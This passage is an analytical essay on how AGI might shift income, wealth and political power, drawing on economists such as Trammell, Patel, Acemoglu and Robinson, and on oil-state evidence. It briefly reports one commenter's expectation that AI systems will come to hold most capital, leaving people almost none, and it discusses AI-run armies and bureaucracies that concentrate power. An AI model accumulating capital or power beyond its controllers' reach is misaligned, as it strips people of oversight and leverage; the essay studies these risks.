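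Nobody knows what return machines would earn after AGI. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 percent, because robot factories could build more robot factories, and returns that high might exceed even Albrecht's threshold. Albrecht also allows that the capital share might settle at 70 or 80 percent. Workers would then still earn some wages, but capital's share would be roughly double the highest that rich countries have seen.

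*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (Song, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about owners, arguing that the rate of profit falls to zero as AGI replaces the last workers. This follows from the paper's Marxian assumption that only living labour creates new value. But the argument gives little reason to expect owners to go without income. If people will pay for a house that robots built, the owner of the robots earns money from it even if, under that assumption, the robots created no new value.

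### Work that customers want a person to do

Customers may still want a person to do some jobs that machines can do. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards these jobs as machine-made goods become cheaper. He calls this work the relational sector, and it includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. His precedent is farming, which employed about 40 percent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 percent today. As food became cheap, people spent their growing incomes on other things, and workers moved to the industries that provided them. Imas cites research that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changes in relative prices.

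He ran his own experiments on why people might pay extra for human work. In one, participants would pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that others, chosen at random, could not have it. In another, participants bid for art prints, and a print by a human artist gained 44 percent in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-made print gained 21 percent. These results suggest that people see AI-made things as less exclusive. They are weak evidence about larger choices, such as whether a patient would pay more for a human nurse than for a machine that made fewer mistakes.

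Imas claims only that labour's share would remain substantial, not that it would stay at its current level. Suppose that workers receive 80 percent of what customers pay for human services and nothing from the sale of machine-made goods. If human services account for 30 percent of all spending, including investment, labour's share is 24 percent. To keep it at 60 percent, human services would have to account for 75 percent of spending.

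Trammell doubts that spending will move that far. In a comment on Imas's essay, he points out that the rich have always spent more than the poor on human performers. Yet people today are hundreds of times richer than in the Dark Ages, and performers still receive almost none of total spending. He thinks this is because people keep inventing new things to buy. On Patel's podcast he imagined a Mongolian in the distant past who expected people to tire of yurts, yoghurt and horses and to spend all their money on singers. That forecast would have been wrong because it left out everything not yet invented. Imas agreed that if new machine-made products appear fast enough, labour's share could fall to zero. He added that economists lack the data to judge, because nobody has systematically measured how much customers would pay to keep a person involved in each kind of work.

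Patel also raised the problem that people who earn a living by serving others spend part of their income on machine-made goods, while automated factories do not buy massages or piano lessons. Money therefore leaves the human economy unless the owners of the machines keep spending it on human services. Some owners prefer to reinvest. Trammell expects those who never tire of investing to save the most and eventually hold most of the wealth. Their preferences would then determine what the economy produces.

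The number of owners also matters, because one billionaire can use only so many restaurant dinners, tutors and nurses, while a million moderately wealthy people can use a million times as many. If Imas is right about what people want, wide ownership of capital would support far more human jobs than narrow ownership.

### From the capital share to particular people

The capital share shows what fraction of national income goes to owners of capital, but not who those owners are. If the capital share is 40 percent, a group that owns 30 percent of all capital receives 12 percent of national income from it. If the capital share rises to 87 percent, the same group receives 26 percent without buying more capital.

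In the United States, ownership of shares in listed companies is very unequal. The middle column of the table below gives the distribution in 2023, as reported by Trammell and Patel. The last two columns show what each group would receive if all capital income followed the same distribution.

| Households by wealth | Part of listed shares owned | Part of national income at a 40% capital share | At an 87% capital share |
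|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | 22% | 47% |
| Next 9% | 39% | 16% | 34% |
| Next 40% | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| Poorest half | 1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |

Total wealth is less unequal than share ownership because many families who hold no shares own a home. Property makes up about half of the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. Trammell and Patel expect ordinary houses to gain little from automation, because houses don't help produce robots or energy, and much of a city home's value comes from being near other people and their jobs. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, so a higher capital share would give them nothing directly.

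Imas considers it unlikely that an economy in which most households earned so little would run out of customers. The economy would shrink only if owners wanted to buy nothing more and also stopped investing. Production could instead shift towards what owners want, including more data centres and robots. Poor households would still suffer, but total income could keep growing without their spending.

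The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported equipment and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If labour no longer limits production, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and Trammell and Patel expect countries' relative incomes to stay roughly in proportion to the capital per person they started with. Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of world income, and foreigners often own them, including about half of South Africa's, according to Trammell and Patel.

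### How equal fortunes drift apart

Even families that start with equal capital would not stay equal for long. Suppose two families earn a return of 10 percent a year. One reinvests 90 percent of it, so its wealth grows by 9 percent a year. The other reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 5 percent. After 50 years, the ratio of their fortunes is

1.09⁵⁰ / 1.05⁵⁰ = 74.4 / 11.5 = 6.5.

At first the thrifty family spends a fifth as much as the other, but after about 43 years it spends more each year while still saving 90 percent.

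Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both families reinvest 90 percent, but one earns 10 percent and the other 8 percent, the first is 2.3 times as rich as the second after 50 years. Large investors often do earn more, because they can pay for better advice and buy into companies before they go public. The share of American corporate capital in private companies rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent by 2025, according to Trammell and Patel. They think AI could widen the gap in returns, since small investors struggle to value secret technology, or narrow it by making companies easier to assess.

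Families have always differed in what they save and earn. Additional capital has limited the resulting gaps in wealth by lowering returns and raising wages, so people without capital gained some ground. People who started with nothing could also save part of their wages. Full automation would weaken or remove both of these limits on inequality. A family that spent its capital could not earn it back by working, and children's wealth would depend almost entirely on what their parents owned and how much of it they passed on.

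Trammell and Patel illustrate how unequal incomes could become with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has all of it. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. They suggest that after full automation the coefficient might settle at a level such as 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and that differences in saving would push it higher. They see a steep, worldwide tax on capital as essentially the only way to contain inequality, but Albrecht thinks such a tax would end up lowering wages.

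This assumes that existing property titles stay valid and that their holders can keep up with the economy. One critical commenter on the essay argues that fast technological change creates new kinds of assets, that an ordinary index fund will miss many of them, and that AI systems will know more about them than people do. The commenter therefore expects AI systems to hold most capital and the human share to fall to roughly nothing. If AI systems obey their controllers, whoever controls the best-informed systems would have the advantage instead, and inequality among people would be greater than savings rates alone suggest.

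### Whether today's fortunes would become permanent

Rudolf Laine, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, argues in *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* that money will matter more after AGI than it does now. He says exceptional work is surprisingly hard to buy today because rich people and companies struggle to recognise talent, talent is scarce, and the most talented people often care more about a mission than about pay. This gives people without money a chance. Investors back founders who have little except their abilities, and small companies sometimes beat rich ones.

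AGI would change this because anyone with enough money could buy unlimited copies of a system that works at least as well as the best people. An investment fund could start hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. People who started poor would lose their main way of overtaking those who started rich, and the rich would keep their positions indefinitely. Laine does not expect people to go hungry, since even modest payments from such a rich economy could keep everyone comfortable. At best, he imagines something like "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

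Laine starts from the same premise as Trammell and Patel but describes a different future. Scott Alexander's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World Than The End Of Capitalism*, published in Astral Codex Ten, presents a version of Laine's argument in which everyone has equally good AI investment advice and earns the same return, so the distribution of wealth stays roughly fixed. This follows only if people also save at the same rate. Otherwise, patient families overtake impatient ones and inequality grows. A moderately rich family that saved nearly everything could overtake a richer one that did not, but a family that owned nothing could not overtake anyone.

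Alexander gives several reasons to doubt that the rich would remain the richest. He considers it quite likely that governments would intervene, since voters who tolerate great fortunes for the sake of growth may lose patience with people who get richer without being needed for it. Heirs might also divide the fortunes. If everyone in a family has four children, a fortune is split 64 ways among the great-grandchildren. But capital that grows by 9 percent a year multiplies thirteenfold in 30 years, so four heirs would each receive more than three times what their parent had started with. They would fall behind mainly relative to rich families with fewer children, and Alexander himself doubts that dividing fortunes among heirs would solve the problem.

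Another of his scenarios shows how a basic income could create new inequality. Suppose that everyone receives 50,000 dollars a year and that capital grows a thousandfold in a year, a deliberately extreme assumption. Someone who invests half of the payment has 25 million dollars a year later, while a neighbour who spent everything has only the next payment. A billionaire's fortune grows to a trillion dollars over the same year, so it is still 40,000 times the saver's. The basic income therefore helps people overtake their neighbours but not the billionaire, and people who have collected it for centuries would be far richer than newcomers.

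Alexander also suggests there might eventually be little left worth buying except prestige goods, such as land on Earth and authentic old objects. Unequal wealth would then affect people's comfort less, though the rich might still be able to buy political influence.

### Whether value would move to new bottlenecks

A different objection to Laine is that "capital" is too broad a category to be useful. An ice cream van and a rare-earth refinery are both capital, but AGI would affect their owners very differently. When labour stops being scarce, high earnings go to whoever owns the inputs that are scarce instead, such as advanced chips, electricity or a processed mineral. Some of today's rich would fall behind because they own other assets.

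This objection has some historical support. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth that railways made possible went to people who traded the goods carried by rail, and little of it to the railways' engineers and owners. AI developers could also receive little of the growth they make possible if competition drives down the price of their models. Alexander warns that even the chip designer Nvidia depends on intellectual work that AI could replace, so an investor might eventually do better with physical assets.

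Bottlenecks can shift quickly. For decades, people ran out of valuable uses for computing almost as fast as it became cheaper, so its share of spending fell even as the number of transistors grew enormously. AI may have reversed this. Patel said on his podcast that renting an H100 chip cost more in June 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had since appeared, because more capable models had made each hour of computing more valuable. If AI and robots make chip factories and power stations easy to build, land and minerals could become the next bottleneck. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to stay small for a long time, then approach 100 percent once robot factories and solar panels fill the available land.

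The objection weakens Laine's claim that current fortunes would be permanent. It gives little reason to expect gains for people who own nothing, because refineries, chip factories, power stations and land are all capital too. When the bottleneck shifts, the income goes to different owners, and people without assets gain only if they can offer what has become scarce. Human attention and company would qualify if Imas is right, but little else seems likely to.

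### Whether equal access to models gives equal income

If everyone could use the same model for almost nothing, a tenant could get legal help as good as her landlord's, and people would pay less for medical advice, lessons and software. This access would reduce what people have to spend, but it would not by itself give them anything to sell.

When everyone has the same ability, competition prevents anyone from earning a premium for it, however valuable it is. If a translator charges 100 dollars for a job that a model can do with 2 dollars' worth of computing, the first translator to use the model in secret earns 98 dollars. When a thousand others have the same model, they undercut one another until the price is close to 2 dollars, and the gain passes to the customers. Most customers then use the model to do the job themselves.

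Income still goes to firms that have something their competitors lack, which might be computing capacity, robots, a licence, private data, a well-known brand or a large customer base. These advantages tend to grow with size. A hospital chain that treats more patients collects more data to improve its systems, and a delivery company with more customers can plan shorter routes. Anyone can already open an online shop, yet many sellers depend on a marketplace such as Amazon to find buyers and have to pay it. A few large firms with few employees could therefore win most markets even if everyone had the same model.

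This argument is plausible, but larger companies might not always win. Google had its own chips and data centres, a huge advertising business and the researchers who invented the transformer, the design behind most current language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it for long periods. Laine would answer that upstarts succeed through talent that rich companies fail to hire, and that AGI would end this advantage. Whether AGI would do so depends on how similar the companies' AI systems are. If all the systems were equally capable, larger companies could run more copies, but local knowledge, unusual ideas and personal trust might still protect some small firms. Very large firms also have customers with conflicting wishes, which leaves room for specialists.

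The number of firms in a country is a poor guide to how widely income is spread. Income from capital would be equal if ten companies made all the profit but every citizen held an equal stake in them. If ten thousand small companies competed fiercely but belonged to a few hundred families, nearly everyone else would receive nothing from them except lower prices.

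## Working out who holds power and whether it can be overturned

After AGI, most people's income would come from shares, pensions or public payments instead of work. These claims have value only while someone enforces them, and whoever commands the police, the courts and the machines could stop enforcing them. An analyst therefore has to trace political power as well as income.

### What rulers need from people

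Besides taxes and soldiers, rulers need administrators and a population that mostly obeys voluntarily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the risks of incremental AI development, notes that democracies rely on most people paying taxes and obeying laws without constant coercion, and that even a totalitarian state needs staff for its security services. The table lists these four needs and what might replace the people who meet them.

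| Need | How people can withhold it | Possible replacement | Who still matters afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Earning less, hiding income, leaving | Taxes on AI companies, or profits from state-owned AI | The owners of the AI |
| Soldiers and police | Refusing orders, deserting, changing sides | Drones, robots, automated surveillance | Whoever instructs, updates and repairs the machines |
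| Administrators | Striking, leaking, delaying | AI that handles permits, benefits and tax files | Whoever writes its instructions and checks its work |
| Compliance | Evasion, boycotts, protest | Automated monitoring and penalties | People whose activities the monitoring misses |

These replacements would probably arrive at different times. Software could take over much of a tax office's work years before robots could police a city. In those years, a strike by tax officials might achieve little, while a mutiny could still bring down the government. Soldiers and police deserve the most attention, because a ruler with reliable force can compel much of the other cooperation they need.

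Compliance is the hardest to assess. A curfew today depends on most people choosing to stay at home, because no police force could arrest a whole city. Cheap surveillance might let a government identify and fine everyone who went out, but only if the systems worked and people still had something the government could take from them.

Replacing people with AI also creates new dependence. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company needs its citizens less and the company more. A useful test for each row of the table is what the ruler would lose within a month if the people who supply that need stopped. If the ruler would lose very little, those people have lost their leverage, even if they still have their jobs.

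### Concessions, repression and democracy

The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson developed an influential model of how people without votes get them. In *Our Argument*, a chapter of their 2006 book on dictatorship and democracy, they distinguish de jure from de facto power. De jure power comes from political institutions, as when an election gives a party the right to govern. De facto power comes from what a group can do to others by force.

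Ordinary people under a dictatorship have no de jure power, but they outnumber the elite and can sometimes threaten a revolt. The threat rarely lasts, because it requires people to organise and the army to fail to suppress them, which is most likely in a crisis such as a depression or a lost war.

An elite under threat can hand over money, use force or share power. Money may not be enough, because people know that the elite will have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed. Extending the vote solves this commitment problem by giving the people who want the payments control over future taxes. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, told Parliament in 1831 that the principle of his electoral reform was "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

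Acemoglu (2019), in *Lecture 8. Institutional Change and Democratization*, gives a simple condition for when a threat is serious. Let θ be the elite's share of national income and μ the fraction of output that a revolt would destroy. The majority has 1 − θ now and would have 1 − μ after a successful revolt, so revolt pays if

1 − μ > 1 − θ, which is the same as θ > μ.

Suppose the elite receives 60 percent of national income and a revolt would destroy half of output. The majority now has 40 percent and could take the remaining 50 percent by revolting. To prevent a revolt, the elite must give up 10 percent of national income, which is a sixth of its own, or find a form of repression that costs it less.

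The example treats the 10 percent as a permanent payment. In Acemoglu's basic model, the elite pays only in years when people are able to revolt. If q is the chance that any given year is dangerous in this way, and people value next year's income at β times this year's, then a payment of x in every dangerous year is worth as much as a steady yearly payment of

x × [1 − β(1 − q)].

Let β be 0.95. If one year in two is dangerous on average, the elite can match a steady 10 percent by paying 19 percent of national income in each dangerous year. Suppose instead that only one year in twenty is dangerous, the elite makes up a tenth of the population, and taxes cost nothing to collect. Even if the elite promised to equalize everyone's income in each dangerous year, which would mean handing over 50 percent of national income, the promise would be worth only about 5 percent a year, so people would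 still prefer to revolt.

Acemoglu also considers elites that keep paying in quiet years because they fear that stopping would bring a revolt at the next opportunity. These elites can promise more, but only up to a limit, beyond which they have to repress people or give them the vote.

Democracy usually costs the elite more than occasional payments would, because the majority can then tax the elite every year. The more unequal the society, the more the elite would lose and the more it is willing to spend on repression. In very equal societies, people have little reason to revolt. Acemoglu therefore concludes that democracy emerges only at intermediate levels of inequality.

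Democratic majorities also face the commitment problem. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) explains that they cannot credibly promise to keep taxes low, which gives the rich a reason to support a coup when they have the chance. Very unequal societies may therefore swing between democracy and dictatorship.

### When a revolt stops being a threat

AGI could greatly increase θ, the share of income that goes to the rich. If capital's share of income rose to 87 percent, the richest tenth of American households could receive 81 percent of national income from capital alone. In Acemoglu's model, a higher θ makes revolt more attractive, so people lose their leverage only if revolts also become more destructive, rarer or less likely to succeed.

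Acemoglu assumes that a revolt always succeeds. If it succeeds only with probability p, and failed rebels get nothing, then revolt pays if

p(1 − μ) > 1 − θ.

Suppose the elite receives 90 percent of income, and a revolt would still destroy half of output but would succeed only one time in ten. The majority can expect 0.1 × 50 = 5 percent from revolting, which is less than the 10 percent it already has, so the elite concedes nothing, although it is much richer than in the first example. It would have to concede something only if the chance of success rose above one in five.

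The assumption that failed rebels get nothing matters a great deal. If they kept their original 10 percent, they could expect 5 + 9 = 14 percent from revolting, and the elite would have to make concessions. If a failed revolt also destroyed half of output and the rebels kept their old share of what remained, they could expect 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 percent, just under their current 10 percent. A government that punishes failed rebels harshly can therefore concede less, if it can find them.

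AGI could also change how much a revolt destroys. Workers who seized a factory in 1917 could often run it themselves, but people who seized a data centre might find that its AI systems obeyed only the previous owners. μ would then be close to 1, and there would be little to gain from the revolt. They could still threaten to wreck the data centre, which might win concessions even if carrying out the threat would make nobody richer. The model leaves out this kind of leverage.

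The type of property an elite owns also affects how strongly it resists democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson expect industrialists to tolerate democracy more readily than landowners do. Industrialists depend on cooperation in the workplace, so unrest hurts them more. Land is also easier to tax, so landowners have more to fear from voters. Owners of fully automated factories would not need workers' cooperation and could not easily move their buildings to avoid tax. They would resemble landowners in both respects, which is a reason to expect them to resist democracy more than today's business owners do.

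### The people a ruler must keep loyal

The elite in Acemoglu's model acts as a single group, but rulers can also lose power to their own supporters. Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), explains how rulers keep those supporters loyal. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the ruler. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) returns to the theory to study uncertainty among elites under authoritarian rule.

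The size of the winning coalition affects what a ruler spends money on. Suppose a ruler has a billion dollars, and a health service worth 500 dollars to every citizen would cost all of it. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the ruler can instead give each of them a million dollars, which they will prefer. If it has 4 million members, each would get only 250 dollars, so the health service buys more support. The health service is the better choice for the ruler once the coalition has more than 2 million members.

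A large selectorate makes coalition members more loyal, because a member who helps a challenger to power may be left out of the new coalition. If the challenger picks 1,000 supporters at random from a selectorate of 100,000, the member's chance of a place is 1 percent. Most members will therefore stay loyal even if the ruler pays them modestly and keeps the rest of the money.

Now suppose that machines replace most of the ruler's guards, censors and tax officials, and the coalition shrinks from 1,000 members to 100. The ruler has even less reason to pay for a health service. If any of the 100,000 could still fill the remaining posts, a defector's chance of a place falls to 0.1 percent and the ruler becomes more secure. But if only 200 people have the skills and passwords to run the machines, the chance is 50 percent, and the ruler has to pay these people well and watch them closely. A smaller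 coalition makes a ruler safer only if its members are easy to replace.

AI might eventually do the work of these specialists too. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that even dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon or overthrow them, and lists loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways AI could concentrate power. If a ruler's machines also maintained and guarded one another, the ruler might need almost no human help.

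In a democracy, the size of the winning coalition is roughly the number of voters needed to win an election. Automation does not reduce this number, because an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's. The coalition shrinks only if votes stop deciding who governs, so an analyst should look for that.

### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) combines the loss of income and the loss of political leverage in one argument. Laine's essay on capital and human ambition is one of its chapters. The paper argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect who stays in power. Governments build schools and roads because productive citizens pay more tax. Technology companies pay high salaries and offer free meals because skilled staff could leave.

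Drago and Laine expect AGI to remove these incentives step by step. Companies stop hiring junior staff, then lay off more senior people as AI improves, until some firms have no human employees at all. The government comes to rely on taxing AI companies instead of wages, so money spent on schools no longer comes back as tax. People without earnings have little to bargain with when the government cuts spending. States also compete with each other, so a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for a basic income could fall behind one that does not.

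The name refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Drago and Laine expect the AI version to be stronger, since oil runs out and states still need people to manage the income from it. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue. They think the curse will be taking hold when the share from AI companies approaches the share that oil supplies in petrostates, about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. But Norwegians live very well, so the source of a government's money doesn't by itself show how it will treat its people.

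The argument is strongest on investment, because a government has no financial reason to train skilled workers if nobody needs them. It is weaker on whether people would go hungry. A basic income that costs 20 percent of national income today would cost 0.2 percent if the economy grew a hundredfold and the payment stayed the same. A little goodwill, or a small remaining risk of revolt, might be enough to keep the payments going. Drago and Laine reply that greed and competition have no natural stopping point, and that people should worry about any arrangement in which they have no power. People might live comfortably for decades under such an arrangement and still be unable to do anything if the payments stopped.

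Drago and Laine also group governments and companies together as "powerful actors" with similar incentives. But an elected government needs votes as well as revenue, so it has a reason to look after people who pay no tax. Their conclusion therefore depends on elections losing their power over governments, which automating work would not cause by itself.

### Mutual dependence in democracy and trade

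Drago and Laine argue that democracy and markets both work because people need one another. A miller who sells bad flour loses the baker's business, and a baker who does not pay gets no more flour. Similarly, a government needs its people's taxes and military service, and people need roads and courts. Even without kindness, each side treats the other reasonably well because it would lose something if the other left. A side that could get everything it needed from AI would lose very little.

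Workers can lose their bargaining power even if trade continues. People can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, because each can specialise in what they do relatively well. But suppose a worker produces goods worth 100 dollars a day, and a machine can do the same job for 5 dollars. An employer might still hire her for 5 dollars or less, which might not even pay for her food, but would lose almost nothing if she quit.

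Being needed is also not enough to give people power. Slaveholders depended on the labour of people who had no rights, and used violence to stop them from withholding it. Pensioners, by contrast, have political power even though few employers need them. In many democracies they receive generous public support because they vote in large numbers. Drago and Laine could answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on everyone else's work.

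A state's dependence on its people as soldiers may matter as much as its dependence on them as workers. Drago and Laine cite research by MacInnes and colleagues on ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could afford bronze weapons and chariots, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of infantry, and power then became less centralised and economic inequality fell. By this reasoning, a country that automated its farms and offices but still needed a large human army might remain more democratic than one that automated its army first.

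### What could outlast economic leverage

Drago and Laine accept that cultures, governments and institutions have much inertia, but they expect economic incentives to prevail in the long run. Elections, law, norms and rivalry within the elite could each protect people after their work has lost its value.

Acemoglu and Robinson explain why democracies tend to last. Overthrowing one is costly, people who have built parties and unions have a reason to defend it, and a democratic majority may have more control over the army. Unions would have little power without workers, but automating the army could strengthen or weaken democratic control of it. Drago and Laine note that an automated army could act with fewer people's agreement, but that software could limit what it was allowed to do. If the machines refused unlawful orders and no single person could change that rule, an elected government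 would have less to fear from its generals than it does now. If one person could change it, elections would protect people only as long as that person respected the results.

Elections also do not guarantee that the majority gets its way. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) argue that the economic effects of political institutions depend on how de jure (formal) power and de facto (actual) power interact. Rich people, for example, can lobby or bribe politicians. A population with votes but nothing else to bargain with might therefore keep its elections and still see its income shrink.

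Law has some support among the rich, because they need courts to protect their property from one another and from the government. But courts can do this without protecting everyone equally. Britain had secure property rights before the electoral reform of 1832, even though fewer than 10 percent of adults could vote at the time. People who owned shares or land would probably benefit from this support for the law, but people who lived on public payments would benefit much less, since a government could reduce the payments without breaking any property law.

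Rivalry within the elite looks more promising. In his lecture, Acemoglu describes Lizzeri and Persico's (2004) theory that members of the elite may favour extending the vote because it reduces clientelism, the costly practice of buying political support with personal favours. This motive does not depend on voters being useful workers, so it could survive AGI. He also mentions Galor and Moav's theory that the elite gains from extending the vote as part of a profitable investment in people's skills, a motive that would disappear if skills lost their value. Rivalry can end when one faction wins, so it protects people only while no group controls most of the AI.

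Norms could restrain rulers as well. Muñoz-Sobrado (2025), in *Universalization and the Origins of Fiscal Capacity*, models a selfish elite that chooses between public services and private gain. If citizens have strong enough moral reasons to pay taxes when the government serves the public, the elite does better by providing services, because people then pay more willingly. In this model, citizens' norms can influence rulers who have none themselves. But this works only while the elite needs citizens' taxes, which could change with AGI. The norms of the people in control would then matter most. Acemoglu and Robinson allow that people can value democracy for its own sake, but they think most groups care more about its economic and social consequences.

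A dictator who no longer needed the population could still lose power. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because AI systems can move across borders and every state is increasingly exposed to cyberattacks. Rulers who depended on automated police would be especially vulnerable to anyone who took control of the software. But this could be a foreign government or a rival general, so a dictator's insecurity does not necessarily give the public any power.

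### Stability as a yearly risk

People who disagree about whether institutions would last may have different periods in mind. One person may mean thirty years and another three centuries. Stating stability as the chance that the political order breaks down in any given year makes their views comparable. If that chance is h and stays the same, the chance that the order survives n years is

(1 − h)ⁿ.

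With a risk of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance is about 90 percent.

| Yearly risk of breakdown | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | Practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

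A society with a 1 percent risk of being overturned each year would seem stable to most people living in it, but it would probably not last a century.

The risk may also change over time. Suppose institutions protect people well at first but weaken as economic leverage fades, so the yearly risk starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every 20 years. The chance of surviving 40 years is 94 percent, but the chance of surviving 100 years is only 54 percent. In such a society, someone who expected elections to survive the loss of economic leverage would seem right for decades, even if Drago and Laine were right about the long run.

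Past breakdowns give a rough estimate of the risk that a democracy will collapse. By Acemoglu and Robinson's dates, Argentina was a democracy from 1912 to 1930, from 1946 to 1955 and from 1973 to 1976, and each period ended in a coup. That makes three breakdowns in 30 democratic years, or about 10 percent a year. Democracy returned in 1983 and has lasted 43 years. If the risk had stayed at 10 percent, the chance of democracy lasting this long would have been about 1 percent, so the risk has almost certainly fallen.

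A new kind of society would start with no record of stability. Even after 40 years without a breakdown, a yearly risk of 7 percent would still be just compatible with the evidence, since a society with that risk has roughly a one in twenty chance of lasting that long. A regime's record could not support a claim that it could rule permanently until centuries had passed, so such a claim would have to rest on how the regime dealt with each threat to its power.

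## Checking the argument against history

The closest historical evidence comes from societies that resembled an automated one in some respect. Governments of oil states need few taxpayers. Great powers have needed huge armies in some periods and much smaller ones in others. The Black Death suddenly made labour scarce, which is roughly the opposite of what AGI would do.

History is long enough to supply an example for almost any conclusion. Four questions help to show how much a comparison is worth:

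- By what mechanism did the cause produce the effect?
- Which features of AI match that mechanism, and which do not?
- Which cases point the other way?
- Did anyone pick the cases because of how they turned out?

Picking cases by their outcome is a mistake that is easy to overlook. If 15 of 20 oil states were dictatorships, and so were 75 of 100 other states, a list of the 15 oil dictatorships would look like strong evidence that oil leads to dictatorship, even though the rate was 75% in both groups.

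### Oil and democracy

A rentier state gets most of its income from an asset, such as oil, and needs little tax from its people. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, set out three ways oil might keep such a state undemocratic. First, the government can keep taxes low, spend heavily on supporters and crowd out independent groups, so fewer people demand a say. Second, it can pay for more soldiers and police. Third, growth from oil may not bring the education and specialised jobs that give workers bargaining power. All three could apply to a government that relied on revenue from data centres, bought automated police and did not need skilled workers.

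Ross tested the claim on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He compared each state's score on a democracy scale from 0 to 10 with its fuel exports as a share of its economy five years earlier. He allowed for income, religion, membership of the OECD club of rich countries and the state's own earlier score. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, roughly a typical difference, lowered the democracy score by 0.49 points over five years. A state as reliant on oil as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait lost about 1.5 points.

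The effect was much larger in poor countries. In Ross's model, a new oil field that exports 10 billion dollars' worth a year lowers the score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income per person is 800 dollars, but by only 0.16 points if it is 8,000. Exports of food and other farm products had no such harmful effect. This fits the proposed mechanism, because farming employs many people and the export earnings mostly go to private owners.

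Ross found weaker evidence on how oil makes states less democratic. Allowing for taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17 percent, though it should have fallen to about zero if low taxes explained the whole effect. Allowing for government spending reduced it by 7 percent, and allowing for military spending by 6 percent. He also reported in a footnote that oil lost statistical significance when he used country fixed effects, which compare each country only with itself over time. Oil states might therefore have been less democratic for some older reason unrelated to oil.

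Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tested that possibility in 2011 with data on 163 countries from 1800 to 2006. Using country fixed effects, they found no sign that oil or minerals hindered democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on such resources. In just eight of them, democracy appeared to decline as resource income rose. The two rose together in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

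*The big oil change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. Most of those two centuries provide almost no evidence about oil's effects, because no country produced even 100 dollars' worth per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, foreign companies also kept much of the profit. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced better contracts on them. By one estimate the paper cites, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. If oil protects rulers by increasing government revenue, its effect should appear only after that change.

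The table shows the yearly chance of a transition to democracy, by the value of oil that a country produced per person.

| Period | Under $100 of oil | Over $100 | Over $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% | 1.22% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to a country's chance of a transition. If the later rates held steady from 1981 to 2002, the chance of a transition over those 22 years was about 56 percent for countries without significant oil, 29 percent for countries with it and 15 percent for the largest producers.

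Andersen and Ross also found a logical flaw in the study of the 53 countries. It followed resource-rich countries over time without comparing them with others. Suppose oil states gain 5 points on a democracy scale while the rest of the world gains 20. Someone who looked only at the oil states would conclude that oil did no harm. Something like this happened after the 1970s, when both groups became more democratic but the countries without oil moved further and faster.

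Even in the reply, the effect is modest and its size is uncertain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if Andersen and Ross dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. They estimate that oil accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries after 1984.

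Evidence from countries that lost oil revenue also supports the argument. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) followed 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then declined for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After 15 years, their democracy scores had risen by an average of about 9 points out of 100 relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 points where the peak came after 1980. As the theory predicts, government revenue fell soon after the peak and protests for democracy became more common. But the countries remained far less democratic than those without oil.

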